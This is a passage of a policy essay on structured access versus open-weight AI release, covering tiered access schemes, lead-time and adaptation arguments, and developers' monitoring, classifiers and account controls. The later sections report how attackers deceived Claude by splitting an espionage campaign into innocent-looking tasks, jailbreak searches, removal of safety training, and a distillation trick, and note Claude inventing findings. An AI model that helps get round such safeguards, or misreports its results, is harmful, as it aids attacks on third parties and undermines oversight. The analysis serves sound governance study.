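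This is stricter than the 2023 proposals in two ways. Seger and colleagues asked developers to weigh risks against benefits, and expected that some models would become safe to publish later. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't let developers make that judgment, and they wanted the rule to apply internationally. But their list covers fewer subjects. It no longer includes disinformation as a reason to withhold weights, although disinformation had worried OpenAI in 2019 and was still on Anderljung and colleagues' list.

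Hendrycks and colleagues based the prohibition on a distinction between states and terrorists. They argued that states can deter one another, as nuclear powers do, because each can threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. Terrorists are harder to deter, so governments have to keep the means of attack away from them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore thought that if a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, publishing its weights might be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal them. They even advised American companies not to try to secure their weights against the most capable foreign spies, since the effort would drive away foreign researchers and probably fail.

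Below the red line, they preferred light regulation. They opposed licensing because best practice changes every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Governments would instead test models' safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. A virologist with a legitimate need could still use the restricted abilities through a service that verified their identity. The plan therefore keeps structured access mainly for the few abilities that are too dangerous to publish.

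### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and dozens of technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Google and OpenAI had signed after first holding back, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business because it had not signed.

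Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
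- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation of stronger models.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks are dangers from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.)

Only the last of these is directly about the danger of releasing weights. The first two address what Amodei calls his primary concern, that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks whether the models are open is irrelevant to that danger. Misuse by criminals or terrorists is his second concern. Someone who shares these priorities will therefore put more effort into chips than into rules about weights. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, saw wide release as potentially worse than theft by a rival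 state.

Amodei thinks open-weight models may be more dangerous, but he wants tests to settle the matter. He rejected the letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a likely exception. He did not specify what test result should stop a release. If regulators could block a model that failed, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on releasing that model, and a developer of open-weight models might reasonably object. If regulators could not block it, testing would inform people about the danger without preventing it.

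Amodei also wrote that he had held his two main concerns "consistently for many years" and that he and Anthropic had always advocated the three measures. Earlier texts support much of this. Seger and colleagues quote a 2023 warning from Anthropic that language models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become real in two to three years. They also quote the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, which sets a capability threshold using a marginal-risk test: whether access to a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse over what people could do without language models. On chips, Amodei had called for tighter export controls in a January 2025 essay, after DeepSeek's rise. The claim that Anthropic never advocated a ban is harder to check because it is about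 what the company did not do. Even if Anthropic has been consistent, it has a conflict of interest, because controls on chips and distillation would also hold back its competitors.

### Tiers in place of a single line

Özcan and colleagues want several levels of access instead of a single threshold that decides whether a model is published or withheld. Developers could release a model more openly if they can show that it is safe, and most models would stay open. If a very capable model exceeds a safety threshold but is useful to science, the developer would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to sensitive health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of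 these levels.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) defines its tiers by what people want AI for. Models for learning would be deliberately limited in ability and open to everyone, with published weights. Models for research and development would come with more checks on users as the models became more capable, and some could still have open weights. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations through services that record their use, and nobody could download them.

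Toh and Jain rate a model on four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the model's tier. A model of moderate capability that can run for long periods and take actions without supervision would move towards the top tier, even if its developer called it educational.

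The two schemes disagree most about the strongest models. Özcan and colleagues would allow their release if developers could demonstrate safety, while Toh and Jain rule out public weights for the whole top tier. That tier covers models "at or near the frontier", so its threshold moves as the frontier advances, which Seger and colleagues tried to avoid. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models only slightly when Moonshot published it, so it would probably have belonged in the top tier. The vetted downloads that Özcan and colleagues favour could leak, as LLaMA did.

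### Who sets the threshold, and whom it binds

All these proposals need someone to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Toh and Jain list three candidates. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody checks their work. Legislators have the authority but are slow and tend to use crude measures. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although better methods keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same computation. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies such as the national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation to set common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet. But the task force's standards are voluntary, and companies follow them largely because their products otherwise couldn't connect with everyone else's. Developers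 have no such incentive to respect an access tier, because their models work just as well if they ignore it.

Deciding which models have catastrophic capabilities is also difficult. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. A higher general score does not prove that R1 was as dangerous, and outsiders had no good way to compare the two because Anthropic had not disclosed its exact tests and thresholds. Specialists can also disagree about the danger. Özcan and colleagues contrast reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making such a weapon still took substantial expertise, but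 they looked at different kinds of AI and presented the danger with very different urgency.

Testers of an open-weight model must also consider what it could become. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, so a test of the original model reveals little about altered copies. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted testers to be able to fine-tune a model before its release, as an attacker would. Anderljung and colleagues point out that even then the results may become outdated, because new prompting methods or tools such as search engines can give a model abilities it did not seem to have. They wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and tighten the restrictions if necessary. The developer of a closed model can do this, but with an open-weight model,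 only the assessment before release can affect who gets it.

Even if testers agreed on a threshold, it would bind only developers whose governments enforced it. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard among companies or countries for when to publish weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was voluntary, and China's rules on generative AI dealt more with content control and user rights than with dangerous capabilities. One company could therefore publish a model that another would have withheld as too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that governments will agree on a red line, since none of them wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Amodei hopes for something similar, and accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party.

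Without such an agreement, the United States can still try to slow foreign developers by restricting chips and distillation, which does not require their consent. But these restrictions affect harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A chip shortage would delay a Chinese model for translating medical leaflets as much as one that could help design a virus. The restrictions therefore lack the feature that made the narrower case appeal to people who valued openness, which was that it would leave harmless models alone.

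## The lead-time case: delay gives society time to prepare

Chip controls can slow a rival developer, and hosting a model stops people from copying it directly, but neither prevents others from eventually building something just as capable. Advocates of another revision of the case for structured access accept this, but argue that access controls can still delay a capability's spread while people build defences. A detailed version of this argument appeared in November 2023, the same year as the narrower proposals to restrict only catastrophic capabilities, and it also came partly from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

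### Why capabilities spread even if nobody publishes them

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) started from the falling cost of training. Training an image-recognition program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

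Training costs fall because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and because better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given image-recognition score about every nine months. Together, these rates make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year, which is close to the fall in ImageNet training prices.

Pilz and colleagues put this into a simple model:

*p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))*

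Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f<sub>h</sub>* converts money into computing operations, *f<sub>a</sub>* converts operations into performance, and *p* is the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve over time, so a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model each year (the performance effect), and a fixed level of performance needs a smaller budget each year (the access effect).

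Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first. Later a medium-sized company can afford to reach it, and later still a small group or an individual can, even if their budgets haven't grown. By then the largest company has more capable models, so it keeps its lead even though everyone else eventually gets each ability it discovers. In practice the leaders have also raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the lead.

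That lead is useful for defence, because a company could use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. But a lead helps less on tasks with a ceiling, where a better model brings little benefit. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can now get far ahead on that task. If an attack needs only a moderately good model, and a better one adds little to the defence, the lead helps defenders less.

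The model assumes that people can use only what they train themselves. Publishing weights removes that restriction. Pilz and colleagues were therefore most concerned about what they called the critical period, between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They wanted developers to preserve this period by giving weights only to responsible researchers, and they wanted governments to use the time to build defences. Shevlane had recommended much the same controls, but Pilz and colleagues expected most capabilities to become widely accessible anyway.

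They made an exception for capabilities that heavily favour attackers. They thought governments might have to restrict the spread of such capabilities, or even the research that leads to them, and acknowledged that full control might still not be possible.

### Adapting to what has already spread

Six months later, two people who had argued for restrictions helped write *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about what to do when restrictions fail. Markus Anderljung, the senior author, had been lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Lennart Heim had worked on the 2023 paper about falling costs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argued that controlling which models exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It cited an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computation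 than GPT-3. A rule that applied above a fixed level of ability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day individual citizens, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues considered both impractical and undesirable.

They had other reasons not to rely on restrictions alone. Safeguards and security can fail, and some developers will release models without any safeguards. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it will also hinder students and people working on vaccines.

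Bernardi and colleagues wanted to keep restrictions while also helping society adapt to AI. They compared this to climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also build flood defences for the warming they fail to prevent. They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. They divided adaptation measures into three kinds according to when each takes effect. To illustrate them, they used the example of a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, in order to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets and sell them to a foreign government.

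- **Avoid:** The company makes the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details out of reach.
- **Defend:** If the criminal sends the emails anyway, training and warning software make employees less likely to fall for them. The company can also limit sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- **Remedy:** If the criminal still gets in, false documents that the company planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful. The government can also discourage employees with relevant know-how from going to work for the buyer.

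None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or whether its weights were public. Adaptation therefore makes it safer to publish weights, as Bernardi and colleagues pointed out. But they also recommended that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. OpenAI gave almost the same reason in 2019 for releasing GPT-2 in stages. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues mainly added an account of what people should do with that time.

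The account still includes little about how long these measures take. Bernardi and colleagues observed that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and worried that AI might create problems faster than institutions could respond. They did not say which of their suggested measures would work best.

### How Amodei responded to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and many people concluded that American efforts to stay ahead of China had failed. About a week later, Dario Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release was roughly in line with past trends. He guessed that algorithmic progress was cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older and cost much less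 to train. By his reckoning, the saving was no greater than the trend would suggest, but this was the first time a Chinese company had been the first to show it.

Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same or more and get a better model, so access to very large numbers of chips would still decide who led. He thought China could obtain tens of thousands of chips despite the controls but not millions, since smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade much more easily than a hundred billion.

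In a February interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he said that the United States could be at most about two years ahead and should aim for that. It might then spend six months of that margin, which he called a buffer, making its own systems safe without falling behind. He also thought that it mattered little for most purposes whether DeepSeek had published its weights, because what counted was how powerful a model was. He considered weak models harmless either way, and he did not want China to get very powerful ones through theft or publication.

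Amodei also argued for lead time, but for a different purpose from Bernardi and colleagues. They wanted companies, hospitals and governments to have time to strengthen their defences against criminals and terrorists. Amodei mainly wanted American developers to have time to work on safety without losing a race to an authoritarian state. He even suggested that a temporary lead might become permanent, because AI systems could help to build better ones. The adaptation argument, by contrast, assumes that others will catch up.

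Amodei also warned of misuse in the same interview. Anthropic tests whether models will provide information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think early 2025 models were dangerous in this way, but said they might be later that year or the next. A two-year lead over China would do little to reduce this danger if Chinese developers, or anyone else, published a model with that ability before defences were ready.

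### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner made the lead-time case most fully in 2025, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wanted to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely. Toner agreed with most of their reasoning: AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or create a pathogen, some people will try, society isn't ready to stop them, and a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejected their conclusion that preventing the spread of such models is the only way to manage the danger.

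Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best models at any given time. Someone who wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI, for instance, can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so those developers remain few and easy to find.

A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model with that ability may be enormously expensive, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly, so more and more people can afford it. Toner compared this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains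 traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

This is a problem for the narrower case because Seger and colleagues deliberately tied their restriction to a fixed level of capability. Toner agreed that misuse depends on such a level, which is why she thought nobody could enforce the restriction for long. Bernardi and colleagues had already observed that controls based on relative performance might remain feasible when controls based on an absolute level did not. But such a rule would not cover older dangerous models.

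Toner also criticised opponents of restriction. She wrote that many of them show that preventing the spread of these models would be draconian and ineffective, but don't address the danger that remains. She proposed treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

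Toner's examples of preparation went well beyond using AI to defend against AI. For cyberattacks, governments could help operators of power and water systems change their security practices, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She noted that she was not an expert in either field and offered these examples as sketches.

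Toner proposed two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay wide availability. She approved of how companies already keep their newest models private, with open-weight equivalents following months or years later. Structured access contributes to this delay as what she called "precautionary friction". The second is to start preparing earlier by forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming. For example, companies can run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that some of its models were close to giving meaningful help.

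She was pessimistic about society's chances if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also acknowledged that someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer, and that a necessary defence might take too long to put in place.

Her argument also leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI systems. Societies have long experience of adapting when a new technology gives criminals better tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues were more willing to apply adaptation to this danger, and suggested measures such as human approval for important decisions. Toner was much less confident that adaptation would help. She did not object to export controls as a way to limit who can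 train frontier models, which was why Amodei defended them, but she thought they were useless for stopping someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

Toner suspected that much of the disagreement was about presentation. When she questioned people who called for nonproliferation, many said they wanted a delay of a year or two, and many worried at least as much about losing control of AI as about terrorists. She thought they emphasised terrorists because the other worry sounded strange, and so gave the impression of wanting permanent and intrusive controls. If she is right, some of those who seemed to move from prevention to delay were stating more clearly what they already believed. But she based this on private conversations, and Hendrycks and colleagues had written plainly that they wanted the restrictions to last.

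### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. Later measurements support her and suggest the delay may be even shorter. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

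The price of using a model has also fallen fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

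The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors match it. This pattern is bad for defenders because the largest drop comes as they start to prepare.

Other methods give lower figures, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at five- to tenfold. The difference hardly affects Toner's argument. A job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $59 in two years if prices fell 13-fold a year and $400 if they fell fivefold, and most would-be attackers could afford either.

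A more important qualification is that these are the costs of running a model, while Pilz and colleagues were concerned with the cost of training one. Cheap use helps an attacker only if somebody has published a suitable model or will sell access to it without effective safeguards. Training costs determine how many developers can build such a model, and the evidence for how fast those costs fall is Amodei's rough guess of fourfold a year and the older figures from image recognition. The other important qualification is that a high score on a science exam is only an indirect sign that a model could help someone in a laboratory.

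### An illustration: how long would people be exposed?

A simple calculation shows when delay is enough. Let *F* be the months of warning that defenders get before a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model. Let *L* be the lag, the months until an open-weight model has the same capability, and let *D* be the months that a defence takes to build. Toner's buffer is *F* plus *L*. The period in which attackers have the capability and the defence is not ready is then:

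*exposure = D − F − L, or zero if that is negative*

The table uses a lag of four to seven months, roughly what recent measurements of open-weight models suggest. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Defence and time needed | Exposure with no warning | Exposure with 12 months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software, 3 months | None | None |
| Patching software, 12 months | 5 to 8 months | None |
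| Vaccine programme, 24 months | 17 to 20 months | 5 to 8 months |

The calculation also measures how much exposure structured access prevents. If the first developer published its weights immediately, the lag would be zero, and people would have no warning and be exposed for the full three months in the first row and the full 24 in the last. Keeping the model closed removes all of the exposure in the first row but only four to seven months of it in the last, or between a sixth and a little under a third.

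An extra month of delay and an extra month of warning have the same effect on the calculation's result. But delaying a release also delays its harmless uses, and a developer can't delay a rival's release. Warning takes nothing away from users, but it helps only if somebody believes the forecast and acts on it, and the calculation assumes that defenders start work on the day they are warned. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), writing about cybersecurity in Lawfare, compare restricted access to quarantine in a pandemic. It gives defenders more time, but they waste it unless they decide which flaws matter most and get the fixes to the people who need them.

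Patching in three months may be optimistic. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software flaws within weeks, and War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, reported that fewer than one per cent of them had been patched. Each fix may take only days to write, but a company that receives hundreds at once has to test and install them all. If that work takes a year, a lag of four to seven months is too short.

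This calculation is simplified and can understate or overstate the benefit of delay. Defences usually arrive gradually, so people have some protection before the work is finished. But attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model, since they might trick a closed one into helping or steal its weights. The lag on a particular dangerous ability may also differ from the lag on general tests. It could be longer if the ability requires rare data, or shorter if a small specialised model is enough.

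### Why biology is the hardest case

Unlike most cyberattacks, a biological attack can spread without further effort by the attacker. Amodei made this point in a January 2026 essay, quoted in the forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*. Defenders have to detect the disease, vaccinate people and treat the sick. Amodei returned to this asymmetry in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), where he answered the letter from companies that defended open weights. He thought building defences would take several years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the US government's emergency programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

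*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND study that found biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders' main advantage is that they have more money, better facilities and no need to work in secret, but the RAND researchers expected this advantage to shrink as the technology became cheaper. Better AI for defenders may not restore the balance. Pilz and colleagues warned that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker model.

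If Amodei is right about the time required, a lag of a few months is too short. Eliminating the exposure in the last row of the table without any warning would require a lag of 24 months, the longest lead over China that he considered feasible in 2025. By November 2026 the best open-weight model was at most a few months behind. A three-year programme would leave people exposed for 29 to 32 months.

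An attack would not necessarily happen in those months. In an excerpt from the January essay published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that he would bet against attacks coming the instant they became widely possible. He saw a serious risk of a major attack once the danger was "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". On that view, the risk grows with the length of exposure, so shortening the exposure helps even if nobody can eliminate it. Delay would then somewhat lower the chance of a catastrophe, which is a weaker claim than saying it gives society time to prepare.

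The lead-time argument also fits some defences better than others. It fits vaccines poorly, because no one can know from a warning that novices will soon be able to make pathogens which pathogen to vaccinate against. Governments can act on Toner's other suggestions (stockpiling masks, monitoring disease and screening DNA orders) without knowing what is coming, and some of these measures could take much less than two years. The RAND researchers proposed speeding up the regulatory review of vaccines and drugs, which reduces *D* without restricting models.

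Some of the quicker defences may be less reliable than they look, though. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that frontier models are getting better at troubleshooting laboratory work, redesigning proteins and evading the systems that screen DNA orders. A screening system that works against one year's models may need to be rebuilt for the next year's.

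For biology, advocates of lead time have to rely on early warning, on defences that work against many pathogens, or on restricting a few capabilities for longer than the ordinary lag. Longer restrictions bring back the narrower case and its difficulties with enforcement. Some early warning already exists. Toner believed in 2025 that the evidence was strong enough to start work on defences against novices making known pathogens. A two-year programme that began then would finish in 2027, and one that has not begun by December 2026 has already lost that warning time.

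## The case from monitoring and revocability

Another argument for structured access still applies after somebody publishes an open-weight model as capable as the hosted ones. A developer that hosts a model can notice some misuse, stop it, warn the victims and correct its own mistakes, even if criminals could get similar help elsewhere. The early case already included most of these powers, but its advocates also hoped to keep dangerous abilities scarce. By 2026 some of them were arguing for structured access without expecting it to keep those abilities scarce.

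In February 2026, OpenAI began offering security professionals special access to its models. The company predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking abilities, some of them with open weights. It therefore wanted defenders to get its best models first.

### What a developer can do after release

Most forms of control start with a log of what users ask and what the model answers. Each request in an attack can look innocent on its own, so the developer has to keep records for a while to see the whole sequence. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from users who reach the model through another company's cloud. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked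 at it. Logging requires storage, investigators and customers who will accept having their traffic stored.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. They are expensive to build. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The developer also has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests that were probably benign, so that a user who slipped past them would usually get something harmless.

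Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them take so much time and effort to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The classifiers therefore still need someone to monitor the logs.

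Identity checks require the developer to collect documents, judge them and turn people away. They establish who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in its cyber programme to sign in with a physical security key. The verification process itself can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply.

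Rate limits cap or slow a user's requests. They work only if one person can't open many accounts, and Anthropic reports that companies distilling its models have used thousands of fake accounts. A high request rate is also a poor sign of bad intent now that engineers run AI agents that send requests all day. OpenAI's systems can block a suspicious request, pass it to another model, or slow it down. Slowing it does less damage when the suspicion is wrong.

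To ban an account, a developer has to connect the misuse to a particular user. This is difficult when the user reaches the model through another company's product. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a company using the API gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole company. The suspension normally lasts seven days, and the company can appeal if it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake.

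A provider can loosen a hosted model's safeguards as well as tighten them. Anthropic allowed the September version, Fable 5.1, to look for software flaws but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that programmers using the company's coding tool would see about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, a technique distillers had used to extract that reasoning.

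Withdrawing a model is the most drastic step and technically the easiest. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers within hours, as described below. But withdrawal harms legitimate users as much as criminals. It also can't recover code already written with the model or a copy trained on its answers, and it doesn't help once the weights have leaked.

### How the controls became products

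Anthropic and OpenAI now apply different levels of control to different customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, and differ only in their safeguards and who can use them. The table shows the arrangements the two companies announced in June and August 2026.

| Product | Who could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Flagged requests go to a weaker model |
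| Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Selected defenders and infrastructure companies | No cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 for biology | A few life scientists (planned) | No biology or chemistry safeguards, but cyber ones remain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | Filters on cyber requests, and the model's own refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Filters relaxed, but the model still refuses some requests |
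| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Defenders with a separate approval | A model trained to refuse less |

The first users of Mythos 5 were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's existing programme for cyber defenders, and the company consulted the US government about adding more users. In September it announced that security professionals and life scientists would be able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through separate verification programmes. Access depends on a person's work, so a biologist who passes the checks still can't use the model for hacking.

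If a member of the public asks Fable 5 something that a classifier flags, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. An OpenAI customer whose request is flagged may get a refusal, an answer from another model or an error message.

OpenAI's programme is larger and has more formal entry rules. By April 2026 it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme, and have a paid account, a physical security key and proof of identity. Organisations apply separately. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test. If they turn off the extra account security, they can lose their approval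 and have to verify their identity again.

The two levels of OpenAI's programme, Blue and Red, differ greatly in how much they help with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for an ordinary user and 2.0 per cent for a user with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Blue may still help with everyday work that the test doesn't cover, such as reviewing code or analysing malware. But help with the most dangerous requests depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red. OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Even organisations in Red need further approval to use it, and they can connect only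 from network addresses they have registered.

These programmes resemble a research proposal called differential access. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested that developers promote access to low-risk cyber capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Even in the strictest case, they wanted developers to put defenders first, so that defenders could prepare for attackers getting the same capabilities. They assumed that capabilities would spread and wanted to influence the order in which people got them. The main practical difficulty, which Kapoor and colleagues had noted, is that a criminal and a security engineer may ask a model the same question, so a developer has to judge the person more than the request.

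### What the companies have caught

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided what to steal.

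The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop them. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long, but by then the group had stolen data. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier.

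Monitoring therefore didn't prevent the break-ins, but it probably shortened the campaign, and it gave victims a warning they might not otherwise have had. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves. Some of the attackers' difficulties had nothing to do with safeguards, though. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

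Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The 832 were only the cases with enough detail to study, so the total number of bans was higher. The bans do not show how well detection works, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed.

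Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, again describes misuse that was often detected only after serious harm. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole over a terabyte of data from one technology company. One of them used an AI service for about three weeks with a key stolen from a victim, so the account appeared to belong to a legitimate customer.

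Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable 5 or its other Mythos-class models in that period, and it involved distillation. The stronger safeguards may explain this, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse. The company also chose which cases to publish, and described them as the most notable, not as typical.

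### Attackers can use open-weight models instead

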